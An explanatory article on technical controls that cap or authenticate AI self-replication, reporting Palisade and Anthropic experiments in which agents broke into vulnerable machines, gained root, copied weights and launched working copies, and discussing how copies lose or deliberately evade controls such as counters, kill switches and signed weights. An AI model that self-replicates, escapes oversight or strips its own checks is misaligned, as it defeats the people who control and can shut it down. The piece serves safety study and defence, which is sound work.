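# Technical controls that cap or authenticate AI self-replication

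## How an AI agent copies itself, and where a control can act

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, reading and writing files, and using websites. An agent is a replicator if it can produce a working copy of itself that can do the same. Conventional computer worms have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s, but they follow fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent can work out how to install itself on hardware that nobody prepared it for. Researchers who study loss of control over AI worry about replicators because an owner can stop a single program by switching off one computer, but stopping a population of copies requires finding all of them.

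Technical controls on self-replication keep an AI agent's copying within limits that a person or organization has approved, or make unapproved copies recognizable. The proposals take five main forms. A developer can sign a model's files, so that a machine can refuse to run any others. A replication counter limits how many copies, or generations of copies, an agent may make. A license requires a copy to have outside permission to run. Designers can also make an agent depend on something it cannot copy, such as a paid account. Finally, they can set tripwires, which raise an alarm when an unauthorized copy appears but do not block it.

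*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces how the leading developers stopped treating self-replication as a reason to tighten safeguards before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, at first included autonomous replication in its thresholds for stricter measures. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Meanwhile, success rates on tests of this ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

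### The parts and the steps

Most of the data an AI agent needs to copy itself is the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Weights, also called parameters, are stored in files that ordinary commands can copy and that are unusual only in their size. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, close to one byte per parameter. It is an open-weight model, which means its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, lets anyone download the weights.

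The harness is the software around the weights that lets the model run commands, keep notes and use tools. Without one, a language model only turns text into more text. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai supplied a harness in an early and widely reported experiment in 2024. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025), the group told Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B to clone themselves, and over ten trials the models produced separate, functioning copies 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. An essay on the result, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, says it fell short of the standard for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though the agents did copy both weights and harness and changed their approach when they hit errors.

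A full copy also includes the agent's prompt, which is the text that sets its goal, and its notes, which are whatever it has written down for later use. Together they may take up a few kilobytes. A copy without them still runs, but it has no task and must rediscover everything its parent had worked out.

An agent copies itself in four steps. First, it obtains a machine by renting one, getting access from a person or breaking in. Second, it transfers the files. Third, it installs inference software (the programs that load the weights and produce output) suited to the machine's processor, starts the model and tests whether it responds. Fourth, the new copy repeats these steps with another machine. Researchers divide the process in different ways. For example, RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, treats staying on the new machine for long periods as a separate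 skill.

The last of the four steps separates replication from installation. An agent that only sets up a model on a server has done routine system administration. Published success rates often measure installation, which is easier, so it helps to check which of the two a given percentage describes.

### Three kinds of replicator

Replicators differ in how many of these parts they carry to the new host. A weight-carrying replicator carries all of them, so it needs a host with enough memory to hold the model. That rules out most computers for a large model, but the copy depends on nobody once the transfer is over. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, a minority of agents, most often ones running Claude Opus 4.6, instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. A copy made that way depends on the repository only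 during the download.

A model-renting replicator copies its harness, prompt, notes and account credentials, but not the model's weights. Each copy sends its requests to a model in a provider's data center, so it can run on almost any computer and use the strongest commercial models, whose weights it cannot copy. However, the copies always depend on an account with the provider. Somebody must pay for the account, the provider may ask who the customer is, and closing the account stops every copy that uses it.

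The smallest replicator is text-only. It consists of a few text files, containing instructions and notes, that drive whatever model is available on the new host. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated something similar, a prompt that spread between applications built on language models through the stored documents those applications look up. Air and colleagues cite this work but class such prompts as a separate threat from models that copy themselves. The distinction is reasonable, because the prompt may run on a different model in each application. For the purposes of control, though, a text-only replicator still multiplies by copying its text.

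An agent might combine these approaches by carrying the weights of a small model and renting a large one for the difficult steps. A fleet might also hold the weights on only some of its machines.

### The Palisade experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published their study in May 2026. They wanted to observe the whole replication sequence, including the break-in. Earlier studies had either given the agent access to the target machine or tested the skills one at a time.

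Each run used two containers, sealed-off software environments that behave like separate machines, on a server with GPUs, the processors on which large models usually run. One container held the agent, and the other held a web application with a security flaw that the researchers had planted. They gave the agent a single prompt to break in, obtain login details and install a complete copy of a model and its harness in the other container. No human intervened after that. The open-weight agents handed the copying stage to a second agent so that the first would not run out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. The researchers ran over 1,000 experiments; the table shows those against the first target.

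| Agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of non-refusing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
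| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the figure readers are most likely to misinterpret. Claude and GPT models run on their providers' servers, and the agent had no access to their weights, so the researchers placed Qwen weights on the starting machine for it to copy. The new agent therefore ran on Qwen. Under the definition of a replicator, these runs measure how well a strong model installs a weaker one, and Air and colleagues present them as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. Only the Qwen rows show self-replication. The best Qwen model succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse, and it is small enough to run on a single A100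 GPU, which rents for one to two dollars an hour.

Most of these agents found it easier to break into the target than to copy themselves onto it. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. In 27 of the 35 runs where it found the weights, it failed to transfer them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of those. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to overflowing context and transfers that timed out. Neither problem is much of a barrier, and the researchers had not tuned any harness or model for self-replication.

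The researchers tested the chain in two ways. In the first, they saved the state of a compromised container and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9% of non-refusing runs at the second hop and 6% at the third. In the second, they rented four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the next machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the copy, which went on to the machine after that. Three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment with the last copy still working. This was a single chain. If each hop succeeded as often as the same model did against the first target, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries, so a replicator with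 this success rate would need to make many attempts, which software can do easily.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy flaw and kept login details where an intruder would find them, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection of a real company network. Each also had suitable GPUs, and the agent was given each target's address. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less alarming outcome on a business network with even moderate monitoring, according to remarks from *The Guardian* repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* (2026). Air and colleagues concede most of this. They think the main bottleneck is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and open to attack, a stage they did not test. They also point out that moving 119 gigabytes leaves traces, though machine-learning companies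 move files of that size all the time.

Because the prompt ordered the agent to replicate, the study measured only its ability to do so, not its inclination. The evidence Air and colleagues collect on inclination is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, over half of the models tested tried to replicate.

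### Anthropic's experiments on cheap hardware

Few servers on the open internet have an 80-gigabyte GPU. If replicators needed one, defenders could concentrate on the few places that have them. Zhou and Freeman examined whether household devices would be enough in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on October 12, 2026. Both work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Their main claim is that small models may be months away from replicating across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, with a slow doubling time of days and no central point at which to shut them down. The claim rests on several separate experiments, none of which demonstrates all of it.

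One test involved setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got inference running on 8 of 9 hardware types. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (2026), the hardware included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, a Google accelerator and a gaming PC. The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports that the model Qwen installed was Llama 3.1 8B. Like Claude at Palisade, Qwen installed a different model rather than a copy of itself.

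Another experiment tested raw capacity. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B on them. No box had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the model themselves, giving each box two of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly six minutes for a hundred-word paragraph. From measured speeds and the amount of text that set-up had required, Zhou and Freeman estimated that an agent running Qwen3.5-9B on such boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to prepare one new host, and one running Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours.

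The experiment closest to real replication used eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices. Each had a debugging port, meant for developers, that was open without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread an installation to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout, as Tom's Hardware stresses, and it again installed Llama 3.1 8B on each node. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, and the small models made poor use of an option to ask a larger one for help. The setup was therefore closer to a replicator that rents a model than to one that carries its own weights, because the only open-weight model tested that could do the whole job was too large to fit on the devices.

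Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close. They extended the historical trend in a general index of AI capability and concluded that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The projection depends on general capability carrying over to this task and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not address speed.

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-9B passed its notes from one generation to the next, success at set-up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Only the notes changed between generations, so a line of copies can become better at spreading while its weights, the largest and most easily checked part, stay bit-for-bit identical.

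How large a threat a slow replicator would pose is open to dispute. Zhou and Freeman used as their model Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) that infected more than two million machines at its peak. A fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined output of about 40 H100s, an earlier generation of data-center GPU. Tom's Hardware finds that unimpressive and adds that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 agent-years. The actual delay would be shorter because the copies work at the same time. Twenty-one doublings turn one copy into more than two million, and at 28 hours per doubling that takes about 25 days. This estimate holds only if every attempt works, every device can host a copy and vulnerable devices never run short, and none of these conditions would last long.

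Outside specialists accepted the general argument more readily than the demonstration. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) quotes Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a standard account of Mirai, the botnet of cameras and routers behind large internet outages in 2016. He thinks self-replicating models will come. He says Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but each new processor type required human work. Having an AI do that work would be new, but he does not think Anthropic showed this "in a compelling way." The break-in step was trivial. He also objects to calling a model split across machines self-replicating, which he considers "not full propagation." He expects a real AI botnet to look more like a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold on a device and takes its instructions from elsewhere.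 Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, disagreed mainly about timing, saying he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027.

If Bailey's objection is correct, the typical infected device would hold no weights, so a control that inspects weights would have nothing to inspect there.

### Hashes, signatures and secret keys

Many proposed controls depend on telling an approved file from any other, and cryptography has standard tools for that. One is the hash, a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a file. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or 119 gigabytes of weights. The same file gives the same hash on every machine. Changing one weight in the last decimal place changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Two people can check whether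 they have the same model by comparing 64 characters.

A hash on its own does not show who approved a file, since anyone who alters the weights can calculate a new hash and publish it. A digital signature closes that gap. The developer holds a secret key, a long random number known to nobody else, and publishes a second number that belongs with it, the public key. Write *w* for the weights, *H* for the hash calculation, *sk* for the secret key and *pk* for the public one. Signing and checking then go as follows:

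- The developer computes the hash, *h* = *H*(*w*).
- The developer computes the signature from the hash and the secret key, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*), and ships *s* along with the weights.
- Whoever receives the file recomputes *h* from it and runs Verify(*pk*, *h*, *s*), which comes out true only if the holder of *sk* signed that exact hash.

If the scheme is sound and *sk* has stayed secret, no known computer can forge a valid signature for an altered file.

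Signing a model's weights does not prevent or detect copying. If *w′* is a perfect copy of *w*, then *H*(*w′*) equals *H*(*w*), so the original signature is also valid for every copy. The signature can show that the weights are unaltered and who approved them, but not how many copies exist or whether a particular copy has permission to run.

Giving each copy of an agent its own secret key can distinguish the copies only if copying the agent's files doesn't also copy the key. The key therefore has to be stored outside those files, for instance inside a processor that never releases it or on a server that belongs to someone else.

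### Where a check can sit

Some computer has to run Verify and act on the result. The place where this happens, called the enforcement point, can be the copy itself, the machine that hosts it, or an outside service the copy needs.

A check inside the copy might be a few lines in the harness that count generations and stop at the third, or a tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights. It costs little, needs no cooperation from anyone else, and travels with the copy. But a replicator writes its successor's files, so it always has the access needed to leave out a line. Removing a trained tendency requires further training on the weights, which costs far less than making the model. Air and colleagues note that such fine-tuning can strip safety training from any open-weight model. Their own runs didn't require it. Qwen models often refused the break-in as unauthorized, but they did so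 inconsistently, depending on how the prompt described the task. Canal told Engadget that for safeguards inside open-weight models there is "nothing robust so far." An internal check still constrains an agent that copies its files faithfully, but not a copy that lacks the check, whether because of an error, because lineages without it multiplied faster, or because the agent removed it deliberately.

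A check in the host avoids this problem. The machine computes the hash of whatever it is about to run and compares it with a list or a signature, and editing the copy doesn't change the machine's list. But an intruder with root access, the right to change anything in the operating system, can switch off a check that runs as ordinary software. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained root access in 35 of 36 non-refusing runs. A host check therefore has to be in the hardware to survive a successful break-in. Manufacturers would have to build it into the machines that replicators can use, and those that ship $55 TV boxes with an open debugging port are unlikely to do so early. Bailey's advice to use patches and good passwords also applies at the host, and it keeps the agent out without any need to recognize a model.

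Neither the copy nor its host controls an outside service. A provider can refuse requests from an account, a license server can decline to renew, and a repository can withhold a download, and an agent can't change these decisions by altering its own files. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict their connections to a short list of safe sites, which Engadget reports worked well against Mirai. Such controls work only if the copy needs the service, and that depends almost entirely on the kind of replicator. A model-renting replicator needs its provider for every sentence it produces. Air and colleagues write that a weight-carrying replicator has "no external dependencies once the transfer completes". It still needs electricity, and a network connection for the next hop, but the host is the main place to stop it.

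The text-only replicator fits this scheme worst. It uses a model that someone else has installed and is entitled to run. A host that verifies signed weights would correctly accept that model, since it is unmodified. Only the text comes from outside, and agents read and write text as part of their ordinary work.

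## How a copy comes to lack a control

A control on copying has to work in every descendant of an agent, not only in the version its developer tested. A descendant can end up without the control in four ways, and a control that stops one kind of copy may not stop another.

| Kind of copy | How it comes to lack the control | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty copy | An error in copying or installation drops the control; the copy has no aim of escaping | Whatever its parent had |
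| Selected variant | An ancestor lost the control, and its line became common because it multiplied faster without it | Whatever its line has picked up |
| Deliberate evader | The copy plans to avoid the control | Anything software can do over a network |
| Assisted evader | The copy plans to avoid the control and has human help | All of that, and possibly physical access to hardware |

A faulty copy usually obeys every other control it meets, so a second, unrelated check will probably catch it. A selected variant also has no plan to evade controls, but it descends from copies that got past the checks in place. An AI that deliberately evades controls can read and reason about a control before meeting it. People who help an AI can do things that software can't do alone, such as signing for a server in person or opening a machine's case.

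### Losing a control by chance

Suppose each copying has a small probability *p* of producing a copy that works but lacks the control. The control survives that copying with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, it survives *N* copyings with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at one in a million and *N* at one million, (1 − *p*)^*N* is about 0.37, so the chance of an escape is about 63%. The average number of escapes is one, but some populations of that size have two or three and others have none, which is why the chance is below 100%. To cut the chance to 1%, a designer would have to reduce *p* to about one in a hundred million.

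A population that starts with one agent and doubles each generation passes a million copyings after 20 doublings, which takes a little over three weeks at the fastest rate estimated for Anthropic's TV boxes. Half of those copyings happen in the last doubling, so the first copy to escape the control usually appears late, among hundreds of thousands of others. But if the control then stops every other copy, the escaped one can spread to the remaining hosts without competition. After 20 more doublings, it has a million descendants without the control.

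The probability *p* covers only copies that still work. Most random damage breaks a program, but a control is often a separate piece, such as a line in a prompt or a number in a file, and the program can run without it. A designer can therefore lower *p* by making the copy unable to run without the control. Biologists measure escape rates of this kind in engineered microbes. For AI agents, the figure of one in a million is only an illustration.

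Removing escaped copies as they appear doesn't necessarily keep their number down. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a mathematical preprint, considers a coding agent that has permission to copy itself for large tasks. A small fraction of the copies start copying outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorized line eventually dies out. But more copies keep escaping from the authorized population. If 100 escape in each generation and each leaves half a successor on average, their number settles at 100/(1 − 0.5), or 200. If the authorized population doubles every generation, the supply of escaped copies doubles too, and their number grows without limit. Defenders therefore have to limit how many copies escape as well as how long they last. These results come from a model, and Cadotte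 notes that applying them to a real deployment would require evidence about how its agents reproduce and how well its controls work.

### When the changes are deliberate

The formula assumes that changes are rare, random and independent, so it doesn't describe an agent that deliberately evades the control. Such an agent tries the change it expects to work, looks at the result and tries again, and one copy can pass what it has learned to the others. The number of times it copies itself then matters much less than what it can access. If it can edit the file that holds the control, copying itself once is enough to produce a copy without the control. If the control depends on a 256-bit secret key that the agent can't reach, a million random guesses have a chance of about 10⁻⁷¹ of finding the key.

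*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this kind of change with slower ones. In its model, individuals divide their behavior between two actions, and the best division depends on an environment that has just changed. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behavior they inherited, so the population adapts only as those whose behavior already suits the new environment become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population need not wait for a rare type to spread. Under agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

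The model wasn't built for copying controls, and its agents have only one number to get right, so it can't show how long a real evader would need. It does show that the long wait for a lucky mutant, which the escape formula measures, occurs only in the Darwinian case. It also suggests that a deliberate search is slower when the agents lack a reliable test for telling good variants from bad ones. Lo and Zhao find that when the test has the wrong target, more search only takes the agents to the wrong behavior sooner. An evader that practices on a poor imitation of a control has the same problem, and it can't practice much on the real control if it loses an account or a host with every attempt.

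### Where the differences between copies come from

Accidental changes to the weights should almost never cause a copy to lack a control. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites a mutation rate for plant and animal cells of at most one in ten billion per base pair and generation, after the cell has repaired most of its errors. At that rate per bit, a 119-gigabyte set of weights would pick up about 95 wrong bits each time it was copied. An agent can easily do better by hashing the file at both ends and copying it again if the hashes differ. The agent has to make the comparison, but that takes one command.

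Variation enters more easily through the text that travels with the weights. Agents summarize their prompts and notes to save context, and a summary may keep the task but drop a sentence that limits copying. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *ClawWorm* that instructions become less accurate when agents pass them on in text they generate, whereas files fetched whole arrive unchanged. Some of this variation is useful to the agent. For example, Anthropic's small Qwen model got better at set-up by inheriting notes.

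A copy can also lose a control through its settings. A new host may need different file paths, memory limits and network addresses, which the parent has to fill in. If the copying command misses the folder that holds a counter, or the license server's address resets to a blank default, the copy unintentionally starts without the control.

An agent may also have to compress the model to fit a smaller host, by storing each weight with fewer bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but the developer's signature no longer matches it. Compression may also weaken a trained refusal, and the developer may never have tested the compressed version. An agent that trains its copies to be better at some task may likewise weaken a trained limit as a side effect.

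Substituting another model is the largest change. In the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, Claude installed Qwen and Qwen installed Llama. The harness, prompt and notes can carry over to the new model, but any control the developer trained into the old weights is lost. The parent may have switched models for an innocent reason, such as the replacement being smaller or already on the host. A hash comparison would reveal the change but not whether it was a copying fault or deliberate evasion.

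### Two cases of selection

Suppose each copy that obeys a control leaves two successors per generation, and each copy without it leaves three. The ratio of uncontrolled to controlled copies then grows by half each generation, and a variant that starts as one in a million makes up about half the population after 34 generations, even though no individual agent has changed. Cadotte proves a general version of this, in which selection pushes a population's average rate of unauthorized copying above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. A safety test of each agent would therefore miss the increase. By the same arithmetic, copies gain little by losing a control that uses none of their time or resources, unless the control actually stops copying. In that case they gain the most, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

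Selection can also defeat a test without any planning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, including one from Charles Ofria. He worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with harmful mutations, without gains in speed confusing the result. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

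Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Mutants that happened to stop survived the test and copied faster than their parents in the normal environment.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some programs now performed the accelerating tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Since programs were tested only when they mutated, the unmutated descendants of a program that passed by luck were never tested. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the running population and deleting any program that would have outpaced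 its ancestors.

The story includes no figures, and Avida's programs are far simpler than a language model. It is still relevant to any control that inspects a copy once, in a setting the copy can distinguish from ordinary operation. Ofria succeeded when he measured the behavior he cared about where it happened and compared it with the lineage's history.

The second case, on real networks, was WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. Starting on May 12, 2017, it reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. The address was unregistered until two researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered it on the first day, and the outbreak ended. The address was an outside service, but the enforcement point was the copy itself, which contained the instruction to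 stop.

Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* examined the WannaCry files still circulating. In the last three months of 2018, the security company Sophos logged 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers. The attempts involved 12,481 distinct files, and the original appeared only 40 times. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the kill switch. They still spread, but the archive containing the encryption program was corrupt in all of them. The samples Sophos ran, including the ten most common, encrypted nothing.

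People, not random error, removed the kill switch. Mackenzie found signs that they had edited the finished program by hand, without the source code, and concluded that they were probably not its creators. SecurityWeek's *Patched WannaCry Ransomware Has No Kill Switch* reports a difference of only two bytes in a version that the researcher Bogdan Botezatu examined. The most common file in the 2018 data, with 29% of the detections, already had no kill switch and a corrupt archive when Suiche described it in *WannaCry New Variants Detected*, two days after the outbreak began. Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware* reports that the security company Kaspersky thought at the time that the version without a kill switch wasn't spreading, possibly because of a bug.

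Errors may explain why there were so many different files. Andrew Brandt of Sophos told SearchSecurity that incomplete transfers between machines might have produced the broken copies, though he had not seen this happen.

WannaCry therefore combines several of the kinds in the table. People removed the control, and selection then made the altered copies common. Losing the encryption probably helped them spread as much as losing the kill switch, since owners had no reason to clean a machine that seemed to work. The damaged versions also kept the original out, because WannaCry skips computers that already have it. However, the figure of 40 makes the original look rarer than it was, because a copy that reaches the registered address stops before it attacks anything and so seldom appears in a log of attacks. Hankins said the kill switch prevented about 60 million detonations in June 2019 alone.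 Two years on, the control still worked on every copy that had kept it, but nearly all the spreading that Sophos could see came from copies without it.

### Whether selection would favor uncontrolled AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects the same tendency in AI generally. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three because developers build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy those that succeed. Constraints put an agent at a disadvantage because they remove options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that one told never to break it can do, and sometimes more. Once AIs produce their own successors, they can edit a copy's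 code as easily as any other program. Hendrycks thinks the least constrained systems would then improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many docile, obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. On their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far developers decide which AI systems get successors, and they have good reason to weed out disobedient ones. Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has more uses and its makers understand it less well.

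The two sides disagree much less about replicators that nobody authorized. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money would have "gone feral" and could become dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives, but they doubt that ordinary AI development leads to this. An unauthorized replicator already copies itself without supervision, so their comparison with breeding gives no reason to think it is safe, though it does give a reason to keep control of reproduction in the first place.

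A 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry makes the same distinction. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three conclude that human control of AI reproduction must be complete. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. Anthropic later published its experiments on cheap hardware, but they don't refute him, since no small model completed the whole sequence alone.

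Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI which hides its selfish aims from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect hidden selfishness to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response. Ofria's Avida programs had no aims, yet selection produced behavior that defeated his test even though he was deliberately selecting against fast copying. This counts against the claim that evading selection requires a prior motive. But Ofria noticed the behavior and his third attempt worked, which supports their expectation that an attentive breeder can respond. He could also see and delete every program in his population, which nobody could do with copies spread across other people's machines.

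### Why a replicator might keep some checks

Even an unsupervised replicator may not leave its evolution to chance. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its own successors. Even a less intelligent agent that copies itself to achieve something could see that a copy with a different goal would compete with it for the same hosts and money. The agent therefore has a reason to make faithful copies and to prevent its descendants from changing.

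Such an agent would probably keep the checks that protect its own goals. It might compare hashes after each transfer, which takes minutes when the transfer may take hours. It might also sign the prompts it passes on so that its copies accept only those. It would have no such reason to keep a limit on generations or a license that someone else can revoke. Still, faithful copying preserves whatever the agent hasn't noticed or doesn't mind, including a fingerprint, which is a detectable property that lets an observer recognize the model.

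The preference for exact copies has limits. Copies can't learn from experience if their notes never change. An agent that wants better successors must judge whether a changed one will keep its goals. Cadotte cites 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on how hard it is for a formal system to establish that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. Selection also acts on the preference. A line that skips the comparison saves a little time on every copy, and a line that tolerates changes will sometimes acquire one that helps it spread.

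## Signed weights and hosts that prove what they run

Developers sign models mainly so that anyone who downloads one from a public repository can check that it came from the company named on the page and hasn't been altered since. A host could also check these signatures and refuse to load any weights that an approved developer hasn't signed.

### How developers sign a model

A model usually comes as a bundle of files that hold its weights (often split into pieces), its settings and the vocabulary it uses to read text. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, that covers the whole bundle with one signature. The signing program hashes every file, signs the list of hashes and saves both in a separate file, so the weights don't change. The developer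 publishes the public key, or a certificate that ties the key to the developer's name, and the recipient checks the files against the signed list before loading the model.

The list can hold different types of file, so a developer could add the harness and its prompt. A copy whose prompt was missing the line that limits replication would then fail the check, even if its weights were unchanged.

Developers who don't want to guard a secret key for years can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the signer's login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the recipient then checks that the signature comes from the expected identity and login provider. A later release of the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also supports keys held in separate hardware devices, so an agent that breaks into the developer's servers can't simply copy them.

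*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the standard's software in April 2025, two months before the specification. Engineers at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer lead the work, and people at Meta, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Red Hat have contributed. Maruseac and colleagues call the standard ready for adoption but don't say how many models developers have signed with it.

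### What a signature leaves to the host

Anyone can delete a model's separate signature file and the weights will still load, because common inference programs don't check for a signature. A host could be built to reject unsigned models, and phones show that such a rule is feasible. An iPhone normally runs only apps with a signature that Apple accepts. Apple can enforce this because it designs both the processor and the operating system. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs that run large models, imposes no such rule.

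A signature is valid for every exact copy of a model, so even a host that runs only signed weights wouldn't block them. The check would catch a model that an agent had compressed or retrained, or an unsigned model that it had swapped in.

It would also catch customers who compress or retrain models for ordinary reasons. They could sign their own versions, since the standard accepts signatures from anyone, but an agent could do that too. The host therefore needs a list of acceptable signers, and someone has to decide who belongs on it.

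### Encrypted weights and the release of the key

Encrypting a model's weights prevents them from running until somebody supplies the key, even on a host that would accept unsigned weights. An agent can copy the encrypted weights as often as it likes, but the copies are useless without the key.

The difficulty is giving *k* only to approved copies. A computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, because calculating on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models. On an ordinary machine, anyone who controls the operating system could then read the weights from memory.

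A trusted execution environment addresses this problem. It is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter its contents. Intel sells the technology as SGX and TDX, AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has offered a version in its data-center GPUs since the H100.

The protected part must also prove to an outsider what software it has loaded, which is the job of remote attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of Claude, sets out how a key server can use that proof:

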